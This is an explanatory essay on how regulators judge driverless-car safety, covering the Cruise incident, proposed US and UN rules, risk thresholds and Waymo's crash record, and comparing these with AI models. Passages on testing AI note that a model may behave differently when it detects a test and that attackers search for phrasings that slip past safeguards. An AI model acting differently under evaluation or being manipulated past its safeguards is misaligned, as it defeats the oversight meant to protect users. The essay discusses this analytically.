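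On the night of 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard but hit her too, and stopped on top of her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi tried to pull over to get out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet at around seven miles an hour before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries, and the human driver fled.

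The first impact might have been hard for anyone to avoid, but the second movement was a failure of the ADS during a manoeuvre meant to make the car safer. A company could drive many ordinary miles without learning what its car does when someone is trapped underneath it.

Cruise met DMV officials by video call the next day. The DMV later said that the footage it saw ended when the taxi first stopped, and that nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video to regulators, but that a bad internet connection had disrupted playback in some meetings. Staff who knew about the dragging didn't mention it and left the video to "speak for itself". Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written report to NHTSA and gave reporters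 a clip that ended before it happened.

The DMV learned what had happened from another agency and received the full video from Cruise on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information, but it let Cruise keep its permit for testing with a driver. The utilities commission also suspended the company's passenger service. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change the software. In 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and it paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business that December.

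California's regulators could act quickly because Cruise needed their permission to operate. But they depended on Cruise for the evidence, much as the FAA depended on Boeing for its knowledge of MCAS, and it took eleven days to get all the evidence. The 2026 rules let the DMV demand information about risky behaviour and require more data on collisions and breakdowns. They also require a recorder that keeps sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, although the most important events in the Cruise case happened after the collision.

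### The SELF DRIVE Act

Companies that want to operate nationwide would rather have one set of rules than a different one in each state. The leading proposal in Congress is the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (H.R. 7390), which Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced in February. It would forbid the sale of an ADS unless the manufacturer has developed a safety case for it. The case would have to support the manufacturer's conclusion that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and explain how the system meets a list of competencies, such as recognising the edge of its operational design domain and responding appropriately to cyclists and school buses.

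NHTSA would have until 30 September 2027 to turn this duty into a federal safety standard. Manufacturers would certify their own safety cases, as they do their brakes, and give them to NHTSA "upon request", but NHTSA would not approve them. In return, a state could no longer ban the sale of an ADS whose maker had developed a safety case, or require its own reports on crashes that the bill covers.

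Brooks criticized this arrangement at a hearing in January, when the bill was still a draft. He compared the safety case to a quiz that manufacturers "write themselves, grade themselves, and never have to turn in". He argued that the bill would weaken state protections without replacing them with any federal driving standard. The version introduced in February expressly preserves state power over traffic laws, registration and insurance, which addresses some of his complaints. It still doesn't require manufacturers to submit their safety cases routinely.

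Jeff Farrah, head of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, defended the bill (Legis1, *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills*, 2026). The industry mainly argues that a single national framework would replace a patchwork of state rules. Latta presents the bill as filling a gap in safety law (Briceno, *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*, 2026). On submission, the bill's supporters can fairly say that federal law doesn't now require a safety case at all, and that under the bill NHTSA could ask to see one at any time.

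That reply is weaker because outsiders can't check a safety case as easily as they can check a car's brakes. They have to read it, and under this bill NHTSA might not read one until after a crash. Requiring manufacturers to file their safety cases, but letting them launch without waiting for approval, would meet much of Brooks's objection and shouldn't cause delays.

The bill is also hard to reconcile with existing law, which requires federal vehicle standards to use objective terms. *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, notes that the competencies are described with words like "sufficient" and "appropriately", which a manufacturer and a regulator could reasonably interpret differently. If NHTSA rejected a safety case, the manufacturer could argue that it had never been told what would pass.

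A House subcommittee approved the bill by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February, shortly after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. Debbie Dingell, the Michigan Democrat who had co-sponsored it, withdrew her support and voted no, though she said she expected a bipartisan law eventually (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). In May Latta tried to add the bill to a wider car safety package, but members of the full committee wanted more work on the text, and the package went forward without the bill. The committee still had no agreement in mid-June, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026).

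Driverless trucks have had an easier time. Another House committee voted 62 to 2 in May for a transport bill that would require a safety case showing that an automated truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. (Despite the title of the article by Peters and colleagues, this was a committee vote and not a vote of the House.)

A separate draft bill would have raised the exemption cap from 2,500 vehicles to 90,000. Brooks objected that, under the bill, applications would also be approved automatically if NHTSA failed to decide within a year. Congress ended that kind of automatic approval for new drugs in 1962.

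### The United Nations rules

Most large car-making countries negotiate their technical rules in a forum run by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). On 24 June 2026, the forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles. An automated driving system must be at least as safe as a "competent human driver", and its maker must show that it poses no unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

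The forum adopted two versions because its members regulate cars in two ways. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval, such as those of the European Union, and lets them recognise one another's approvals. A Global Technical Regulation contains similar requirements but can also work under self-certification, which the United States uses. The global regulation doesn't bind American companies unless NHTSA adopts it through rulemaking. China told the forum that its national rules would build on the draft and add more detail.

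The rules require four main things of a manufacturer:

- It must have a safety management system, meaning set procedures for finding hazards, deciding who can approve a release and learning from incidents. Auditors check these procedures, so they examine the company as well as the car.
- It must test the ADS in simulation, on a track and on public roads.
- It must write a safety case that uses the results to argue that the system can safely do the whole task of driving.
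- It must monitor its vehicles in service and report how they perform.

Each kind of test makes up for weaknesses in the others. In a simulator, engineers can safely repeat a scene of a child running into the road a million times with small variations, but the results are misleading if the simulated car brakes better than the real one. The rules therefore require manufacturers to show that their simulators are credible. A track test uses the real car and a dummy child, but it covers only situations that someone has thought to set up. Tests on public roads expose the car to situations nobody planned, but they put the public at some risk and include long stretches in which nothing happens.

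An assessor can then run confirmatory tests. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises draft guidance that lets the assessor choose scenarios based on claims in the safety case, including ones at the edge of the operational design domain or outside it. If the car has a collision during testing, the maker has to find the root cause. If the ADS contributed to the collision, the maker must show before approval how it has dealt with the problem.

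The rules mostly lack a fixed set of tests with pass marks. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The same regulation has to cover a car that drives itself only on motorways and a taxi in a crowded city centre, and few tests would suit both. Fixed tests also give makers a reason to prepare for the tests. A learned system might stop perfectly for the standard dummy on the test track but fail to stop for a person in a wheelchair, even if nobody intended to cheat as Volkswagen did.

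Safety cases give less certainty, because two authorities could read the same one and disagree. Each authority also needs staff who can find the weak point in an argument that the manufacturer knows far better than they do. The drafting group has listed the safety-case requirements and mutual recognition for further work. Morrison's plan for NHTSA instead favors tests that any manufacturer can run and know it has passed. This would be easier to enforce, but the tests would have to be much better than the ones regulators have now.

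The drafters also had to decide which harms the rules should cover. In May an expert from the group Sentient Futures proposed including animals among the "other road users" that the rules protect. Some delegates asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the experts postponed the question to a later meeting.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, requires the government to write a statement of safety principles designed to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes drunk and distracted driving. It resembles a test that British courts already use, under which motorists commit an offence if they drive below the standard of a competent and careful driver.

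A vehicle needs ordinary type approval and separate authorisation as self-driving. The Act makes a company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, responsible for how the vehicle drives. The person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for the way it drives while the system is in control. If the vehicle has no such person, its operator needs a licence. The Act also makes it a crime for these companies to withhold safety information from the regulator or give it false information, which was the problem at Cruise.

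Most of this depends on detailed regulations. In 2025 the government set a target of putting the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027. It also brought forward a permit scheme so that small taxi and bus services without a safety driver could begin pilots from spring 2026. Britain is therefore also introducing driverless cars in stages, although its full authorisation system comes after the pilots.

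### What AI models lack

Regulators of driverless cars have three advantages that regulators of general-purpose AI models don't.

A robotaxi company can specify the streets, speeds and weather its car will drive in, known as its operational design domain, then test the car in those conditions and program it to stay within them. An AI company can forbid certain uses in its terms of service and filter some requests, but it can't confine a general-purpose model in the same way. A narrower product is easier to confine. If a bank builds an assistant that can only look up balances and block lost cards, a regulator could ask the bank to define a similar domain, though the approval would cover the assistant and not the model underneath it.

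Human drivers also provide a baseline. About 36,640 people died in American traffic in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles, according to an early NHTSA estimate that Venable reports. People still disagree about whether matching that record is enough for an ADS, but they can compare the two. For some work that AI models do, such as writing software, researchers can compare a model's mistakes with a professional's. But nobody has a comparable figure for how often people would cause a disaster with or without a model's help.

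Finally, permission comes in stages. Each of California's permits lets a company put more people at risk than the last, and requires evidence from the earlier stage, when fewer people were at risk. AI companies often start with a small group of customers too, but they generally decide for themselves when to widen access, and a model can go from a few thousand users to many millions in a day. Going back a stage can also be harder with AI. The DMV took away Cruise's driverless permits and let it continue testing with a driver, but an AI company can't take back a model's weights once people have downloaded them.

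## How much risk is acceptable

California's officials must decide whether a driverless car poses an "unreasonable risk" without a definition of how much risk is unreasonable. A risk threshold, which is a stated limit on how likely a harm of a given severity may be, would give them one.

Instead of using such limits, regulators can compare a product with what it replaces, weigh its harms against its benefits, or require the maker to keep reducing the risk until further effort would be out of proportion to the safety gained. Many standards combine these approaches.

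### Absolute limits

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours comes from dividing an overall accident target among the failures that could cause an accident. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives the overall objective for an aircraft's systems as less than one accident in 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each may occur at most once in a billion hours. That is more than 100,000 years of continuous flight, which is too long to observe in tests, so engineers have to calculate the rate.

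The FAA's numerical limit on catastrophic failures is less rigid than it sounds, because the agency publishes its method as guidance and lets manufacturers propose other ways to comply (*System Design and Analysis*, 2024). The regulation itself also forbids designs in which any single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is. Both rules depend on classifying failures correctly. Boeing could rely on one sensor for MCAS because it had classified a false activation as less than catastrophic.

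The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted safety goals in 1986, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Under these goals, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident for people living near a plant should not exceed 0.1% of their risk of death from all other accidents. Accidents killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year at the time, so the goal was about 5 in 10 million a year. NRC (1997) gives a matching 0.1% goal for cancer deaths.

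Engineers usually work with a different figure, the core damage frequency, which is the yearly chance that a reactor's fuel overheats and is badly damaged. The 1986 policy gave no number for it. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the NRC's history of the goals, reports that in 1980 the agency's expert advisers proposed 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for a large fuel melt. NRC (2000) shows them using the same value for core damage. A hundred reactors that only just met it would average one such accident a century. Most of these accidents would kill nobody if the containment building held, as it did at Three Mile Island. The commission has insisted that its safety goals are "goals" and not limits, so a plant that misses one doesn't automatically lose its licence.

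Absolute limits on risk vary enormously, even though they look scientific. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. British rules on transporting dangerous substances accept a yearly chance of one in a million. Swiss rules for tunnels and fixed installations accept one in 100 billion, which is 100,000 times stricter. Few regulators seem to have derived their numbers from costs and benefits, and most appear to have copied them from another industry or country.

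### Comparison with a human driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act and the UN rules both measure driverless cars against a competent human driver. In June 2026 the British government published the draft safety principles that the Act requires in the consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). It proposed to set the standard at the Act's minimum. Some people had asked for a higher standard because machines don't get tired or drunk. The government replied that nobody had defined one in a way officials could measure, and that demanding one would delay the safety benefits.

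It also declined to set a number, such as a percentage reduction in collisions. Early pilots will be too small to produce statistically significant results, and crash figures will be available only once the cars are on the road. Although the standard sounds like a comparison of accident rates, officials deciding on approval will instead look for behaviours such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather, much as an examiner does in a driving test.

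### Benefits and effort

A fixed limit on risk would work badly for medicines. Many cancer drugs damage healthy cells, which patients may reasonably accept to survive but wouldn't accept from a cold remedy. The FDA therefore sets no numerical limit when it weighs a drug's benefits against its risks. In 1998 it approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, with strict controls to keep the drug away from pregnant women. This approach is easier to justify because the patient who takes the risk is usually also the one who might get better, and can refuse.

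Maritime regulators have tried to quantify the balance between risk and benefit. They used company revenues to estimate how much economic benefit aviation produces for each death it causes, then applied that ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues point out that this method would suit AI badly, because many of AI's possible benefits, such as basic scientific discoveries, may never be reflected in anyone's revenue.

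British safety law often requires people who create a risk to keep it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, a principle engineers trace to the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. A company can stop adding safety measures only when the cost of the next one would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. If a guard on a machine would prevent injuries valued at £10,000, a factory can't refuse to fit it because it costs £12,000, but it could if the guard cost £1 million. Critics say the principle is vague and encourages too much caution.

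A rule that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) would, on its own, allow a very dangerous product if nobody knew how to make it safer. British nuclear regulators avoid this by combining ALARP with absolute limits. They treat a member of the public's yearly risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, the operator has to show that the risk is ALARP.

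### The argument for early release

If a driverless car has to be better than a human driver, how much better? In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND argued that slightly better was enough. Their report, *The Enemy of Good*, is probably the best-known argument against waiting for a safer product. As explained in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), it runs roughly as follows:

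1. Human drivers kill tens of thousands of Americans every year and will continue to do so.
2. Cars that are 10% safer than the average driver would prevent some of those deaths as soon as people started using them.
3. Driverless cars improve with experience, and they would get far more of it in widespread use than in small test fleets.
4. Regulators who wait until the cars are nearly perfect therefore give up the early savings and also slow the improvement.

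Kalra and Groves modeled how road deaths would change depending on how safe driverless cars must be before they go on sale. In one scenario, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and account for 80% of miles driven after 40 years. These cars save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another scenario, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People then adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 by 2070.

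Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios, and in all of them releasing driverless cars early saved more lives over the long term. In the least favourable cases the totals were about equal, according to *The Enemy of Good*, Urbanism Next's summary of the report. Those cases required the cars to improve quickly without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse ran a company developing driverless vehicles, and said that he had no influence on the work.

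The history of airbags gives their view some support. Early airbags endangered some of the people they were meant to protect, and manufacturers redesigned them after seeing who was getting hurt. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, cite estimates of 320 deaths from airbags by the start of 2009 and about 50,000 American lives saved by 2017. But the same researchers, who work for Waymo, observe that fundamental improvements to a safety technology tend to slow after it goes on sale.

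Learning also explains less of the gap in lives saved between the two RAND scenarios than one might expect. The cars become nearly perfect in 2035 with early release and in 2040 without it. Much of the gap must therefore come after 2040, when the cars are equally safe in both scenarios but far more people are already using them in the early-release scenario. This makes the estimate depend heavily on how slowly people replace their cars.

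The model also uses average death rates, which are a good guide when crashes are unrelated. Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, but a fleet of robotaxis runs the same software and may rely on the same network, so it could have an excellent record over millions of ordinary miles and still fail in thousands of places at once. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a group of robotaxis that got stuck in San Francisco, reportedly because a concert elsewhere had overloaded the mobile network. Nobody knows how such a fleet would behave in an earthquake, when fire engines need the same streets.

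Total deaths can also fall while deaths in one group rise. Suppose a country has 10,000 road deaths a year, including 2,000 pedestrians. Driverless cars then halve the total to 5,000 but double pedestrian deaths to 4,000. This saves 5,000 lives a year, but pedestrians face twice the danger so that people in cars can be much safer. Koopman and Widen use a similar example to argue that safety should include limits on patterns of harm as well as on the total. Under Britain's draft principles, developers should likewise avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk" to any group of road users.

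So far, this fear doesn't seem to have come true. The British consultation cites Waymo's own research on 56.7 million driverless miles in the United States, which found 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 82% fewer involving cyclists than with human drivers. These figures compare robotaxis with human drivers, but some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus, which is much safer than a car with a human driver. A robotaxi can therefore be safer than the average driver and still be more dangerous than the journey it replaces.

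These points favour releasing driverless cars in limited numbers and watching how they affect each group of road users. They don't make a strong case for waiting until the cars are nearly perfect. Kalra herself thought the right standard probably lay between slightly better than the average driver and nearly perfect, because a public backlash after a bad crash could stop the whole industry.

### Rare disasters and AI models

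AI companies could make a similar argument for releasing their models early. A delay keeps useful tools from people, and developers learn a lot from what users do. But much of the loss in the RAND estimate comes from decades of slow adoption, whereas people can start using a new AI model the day it comes out, so holding it back for three months would deprive them of roughly three months of its benefits.

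General-purpose models also lack the single human baseline that driverless cars have. A regulator could compare a model's medical advice with a doctor's, but would still have to decide how to count the help the model gives to someone planning a cyberattack.

The largest difficulty is that a small chance of an enormous harm can outweigh everything else. A single car crash can kill only so many people, but some of the harms researchers worry about from AI have no such limit. Suppose a model saves 500 lives a year through good medical advice but also brings the following risks (all figures are invented).

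| Harm | Chance in a year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | Certain | 50 | 50 |
| Cyberattack that shuts down hospitals | 1 in 10 | 200 | 20 |
| Engineered pandemic that needed the model's help | 1 in 10,000 | 10 million | 1,000 |

The expected number of deaths is 1,070, more than twice the number of lives saved, and the pandemic risk accounts for 93% of them. If the chance of a pandemic is one in a million instead, the total falls to 80 and the model looks well worth releasing. Ordinary use would not reveal which estimate was right, because even at the higher risk, the model would have about a 99.9% chance of going ten years without contributing to a pandemic.

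Some experts would give the worst outcomes even more weight. In 1980 the NRC's advisers proposed counting early deaths in one large accident more heavily than the same number spread across separate accidents. They raised the number of deaths to the power of 1.2, so an accident that killed 1,000 people would have counted as about 4,000 deaths. Rabanser and colleagues have a related concern about AI agents. They keep safety violations out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare catastrophes.

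Calculations like the one in the table can also be abused. Anyone who wants to stop a product can imagine a disaster large enough to outweigh its benefits, and the argument always works if nobody has to defend the probability. Koessler and colleagues made a milder version of this point in 2024. They found that AI companies mostly asked whether a model's abilities could lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that harm was, which can make restrictions too tight.

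### Numerical thresholds for AI

Despite these difficulties, Koessler and colleagues want companies to state numerical limits on risk. One example is a rule that a model must not add more than a given number of percentage points to the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage. They leave the numbers blank and think regulators have more right than companies to set them.

A company could then work backwards from the limit to the model's abilities. Suppose a regulator will tolerate one additional biological attack in 10,000 years, and analysts think that 50 people a year would seriously attempt one with the model's help. The model may raise each person's chance of success by at most two in a million. The company would have to judge which abilities would exceed that limit and set its capability thresholds accordingly. If 500 people a year would try, the permitted increase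 falls to two in ten million. No experiment with volunteers could measure increases this small, and the number of would-be attackers is mostly guesswork.

Koessler and colleagues would use risk limits to inform decisions but not to make them automatically, because the estimates are uncertain. There have been few serious incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them. A strict limit would also give a company a reason to produce a low estimate, and the uncertainty would make that easy. To reduce this temptation, they suggest asking separate assessors about separate steps of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it. If a model appeared to exceed the limit, that might trigger further tests or a report to the company's board or a regulator.

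Rough numbers still have some uses. A company that sets its limit before it estimates the risk will find it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Measuring risks in a common unit also helps the company notice when it is spending heavily on a small danger and neglecting a larger one.

A risk limit has to specify which harms it covers and over what period. American rocket-launch rules once had three separate limits of 30 in a million, for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. Regulators later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which kept the overall level about the same. If an AI company had a separate allowance for each danger, it could stay within each one while the total risk grew. A limit on harm within 12 months might suit a company's planning, but it would miss harm from a weapon that took someone three years to build.

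Later work has tried to connect capability thresholds more closely to harm. Ziosi and colleagues describe proposals that use numerical risk tiers and detailed scenarios of how harm could occur, and others that would consult the public about how much risk is acceptable. They also mention robust decision making, a method from climate and disaster planning in which analysts test a decision against many possible futures, much as Kalra and Groves did with their 500 scenarios. They consider such methods largely untested for frontier AI.

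Regulators in older industries have also had to set rules without reliable risk estimates. The United States licensed nuclear reactors for years before a 1975 study provided a method for estimating the risk of a serious accident. Until then, engineers planned for pessimistic accident scenarios and added several layers of protection. The FAA still requires particular design features or reliability tests for some evacuation equipment instead of applying its probability rules, because emergencies vary too much for anyone to calculate the odds. An AI regulator could likewise require specific safeguards while risk estimates remain poor, although reactor engineers understood their machines much better than anyone understands a frontier model.

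### Marginal risk

AI companies increasingly ask how much a model adds to existing risk, which they call its marginal risk. This is reasonable because if people can already download a model that explains how to write a certain kind of malware, withholding another that explains it equally well prevents little harm. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

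A company can make the same model look dangerous or harmless by choosing the baseline it is compared with. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers use several baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and their competitors' models.

Risk can also build up when each new model is judged against those already on the market. If every new model may be 10% riskier than the riskiest one available, risk could grow almost tenfold after 24 releases. Medical devices can become riskier in a similar way when each one needs only to resemble the last. European transport regulators use a stricter standard, known by the French abbreviation GAMAB, which requires a new system to pose no more risk than the best existing ones.

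If a developer expects a competitor to release an equally dangerous model next month, it can argue that its own release will make little difference. The competitor can argue the same. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

Fixing the baseline at a particular date would stop the drift but would eventually block models that made little difference to safety. A regulator could instead use marginal risk to judge each release and set an absolute limit on the risk from all models together. No company could apply that limit alone, because it would also need its competitors' risk estimates.

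## How much testing shows that a failure is rare

A numerical limit on risk is only useful if someone can show that a product meets it. The obvious way is to test the product many times and count the failures. This works well for common failures, but the number of tests needed quickly becomes impractical as failures get rarer.

### The rule of three

If a product fails with probability *p* on each use, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*np*) for small *p*. When testers see no failures, statisticians usually estimate how high the failure rate could still be by finding the *p* at which that result would have a 5% chance. Setting e^(−*np*) equal to 0.05 gives *np* ≈ 3, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

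By the rule of three, after *n* trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the trials can't show that. In the earlier example, a country tested fifty toasters for the equivalent of a year each. If none caught fire, the test would rule out only fire rates above about 6% a year. To support its limit of one fire a year for every ten million toasters, the country would need 30 million toaster-years without a fire.

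The 3 comes from choosing 95% confidence. It becomes 4.6 at 99% confidence and 0.7 at 50%, which car makers sometimes accept for components. With one failure, the 95% limit rises to 4.7/*n*, so testers need almost 60% more trials to support the same claim.

### Cars and aircraft

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, applies this to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was no more deadly than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

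Other claims need even more driving. The table gives the distances that Kalra and Paddock calculated, all at 95% confidence.

| What the company wants to show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| What the rate is, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million |

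The last row assumes that the cars really are 20% safer and that the company wants an 80% chance of proving it. If the cars were only 5% safer, the company would need to drive them 215 billion miles to prove that they caused fewer deaths. Proving that they caused fewer injuries would take much less driving because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a paper published by SAE International, objects that calculations like these rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The error matters little for cars that are 20% safer, since the fleet would have about 100 deaths over 11 billion miles, but it matters a lot for much safer cars. For cars that are 80% safer, one of RAND's formulas gives only 78 million miles, although even a perfect record over that distance wouldn't show that the cars are safer. An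 exact calculation gives about 580 million miles for an 80% chance of showing it. Testing could therefore show that a very safe fleet is safer with far less driving than the billions of miles usually quoted from the study.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing cannot practically show that aircraft software is reliable enough. By the rule of three, showing that software causes a catastrophic failure less than once in a billion flight hours would take three billion hours of testing without one. A thousand test computers running continuously would need more than 300 years.

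### Testing an AI model

If an AI model safely handles all thousand requests in a test, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. If people use the model a billion times a day, that rate would mean three million failures a day. To show that the model would fail no more than once a day, a company would need three billion tests without a failure.

Testing an AI model is much cheaper than driving test miles, and a company can run millions of tests automatically. But a person or a program has to detect the failures. In their study of AI agents, Rabanser and colleagues used a language model to judge whether an agent had broken rules such as those protecting personal data. If such a judge detects only half the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* tests with no detected failures doubles to 6/*n*.

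The rule of three also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the system stays the same, and neither assumption is safe for AI models.

A thousand tests may provide much less information than they seem to. If a company asks a hundred questions ten times each, it learns how consistent the model is but covers only a hundred situations. Small changes in wording can also change the result. Rabanser and colleagues check whether an agent that can handle "cancel my subscription" can also handle "end my plan". The model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

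Misuse causes a bigger problem, because attackers don't choose their requests at random. Suppose one phrasing in a million gets past a model's safeguards. A thousand random tests would have about a 0.1% chance of finding it. An attacker can write a program that tries variations until one works, then post the working phrasing online. For people who copy it, the failure rate may be close to 100%, even if the average rate in testing was very low. Even without a shared phrasing, someone whose attempts each have a one in a thousand chance of working will probably succeed within a thousand attempts. More random tests would do little to solve this, so the company needs testers who search for weaknesses as attackers do. But the rule of three doesn't apply to their results, because nobody knows how closely their search matches a future attacker's.

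Updates break the other assumption, since even a small change to a neural network can have large effects. A company that retrains a model after a million tests without a failure can't tell how many of them still count as evidence about the new version. The safest option is to run the tests again, which is practical for a thousand automated requests but not for hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

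### Waymo's record

Waymo has come closer than any other robotaxi company to proving its cars safe by driving them. By the end of June 2026, they had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. On its safety page, Waymo compares their crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes per million miles | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
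|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row represents about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers. If the human figure is right, so few crashes would be very unlikely unless the true reduction was at least 85%.

Human drivers and robotaxi companies report crashes differently, so Waymo adjusts the human figures before comparing them with its own. Waymo's figures come from the reports it must send NHTSA, which in the earlier years covered even minor contact. The human figures come from police records in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, which tend to have more crashes. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because the police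 never hear about roughly a third of them. It makes no such adjustment for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault or who was hurt, including people outside its car.

The results have been fairly stable as the mileage has grown. An earlier study by Waymo researchers found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a comparison of the kinds of crash that robotaxis and people have. In a study of insurance claims, researchers at the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles than for human drivers in general. The reduction was 90% when compared with people driving recent models, so the safety features of newer cars explain little of the difference.

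#### An independent check

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed many duplicates, as well as events on private property or with a person driving, which left 736 crashes. They then read each crash description and decided whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, ignoring the high cost of the car's sensors. They judged that only 22% were likely to have been reported.

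On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes, over about 50 million miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a 76% reduction in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and a 4% increase in Austin, where there was little data. The cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often, and other drivers ran into them 40% less often.

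Deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report is subjective, although at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each. They also had to rely on Waymo for its mileage, because companies must report crashes but not miles. Waymo is the only company that publishes enough mileage data for such a study, so nobody outside the other companies can work out how often their cars crash. But the IIHS researchers used a different method and got almost the same result for injuries, so Waymo's figures are hard to dismiss as a product of how it chose to count.

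#### What the record leaves out

These figures don't cover all the ways a robotaxi can cause harm. Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car, because police records treat human drivers' vehicles the same way. If a robotaxi swerves and two other cars hit each other, or if it delays a fire engine, the figures won't include it. Zipper (2026) reports in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that many Waymo cars stopped and blocked major junctions during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025.

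Researchers whom Zipper interviewed raised other objections. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan noted that Waymo had mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 miles an hour or less. The comparison excludes freeways for both Waymo and human drivers, so it is fair for the streets it covers, but it doesn't show how safe the cars are at high speed. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University pointed out that about half of Waymo's mileage in California was without passengers, so nobody inside could be hurt. This can't explain much of the result, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo's airbags also deployed much less often.

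Koopman's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that Waymo adds up miles driven by many versions of its software. He thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update. Waymo replies that dividing the miles among versions would weaken the statistics, and that researchers often group different versions of a safety technology. Combining the miles is reasonable for estimating how much good Waymo has done so far, but it is less reassuring to someone deciding whether to approve the next version.

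After an update, evidence about injury crashes builds up much faster than evidence about deaths. At five million miles a week, human drivers would be expected to have about 19 injury crashes a week and Waymo about three, so a serious decline in ordinary driving would show up within weeks. The same fleet would need about a year without a death to reach RAND's 275 million miles. Waymo relies on a safety case to show that a new version is safe enough to release, and doesn't claim that its crash record shows this.

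#### Deaths

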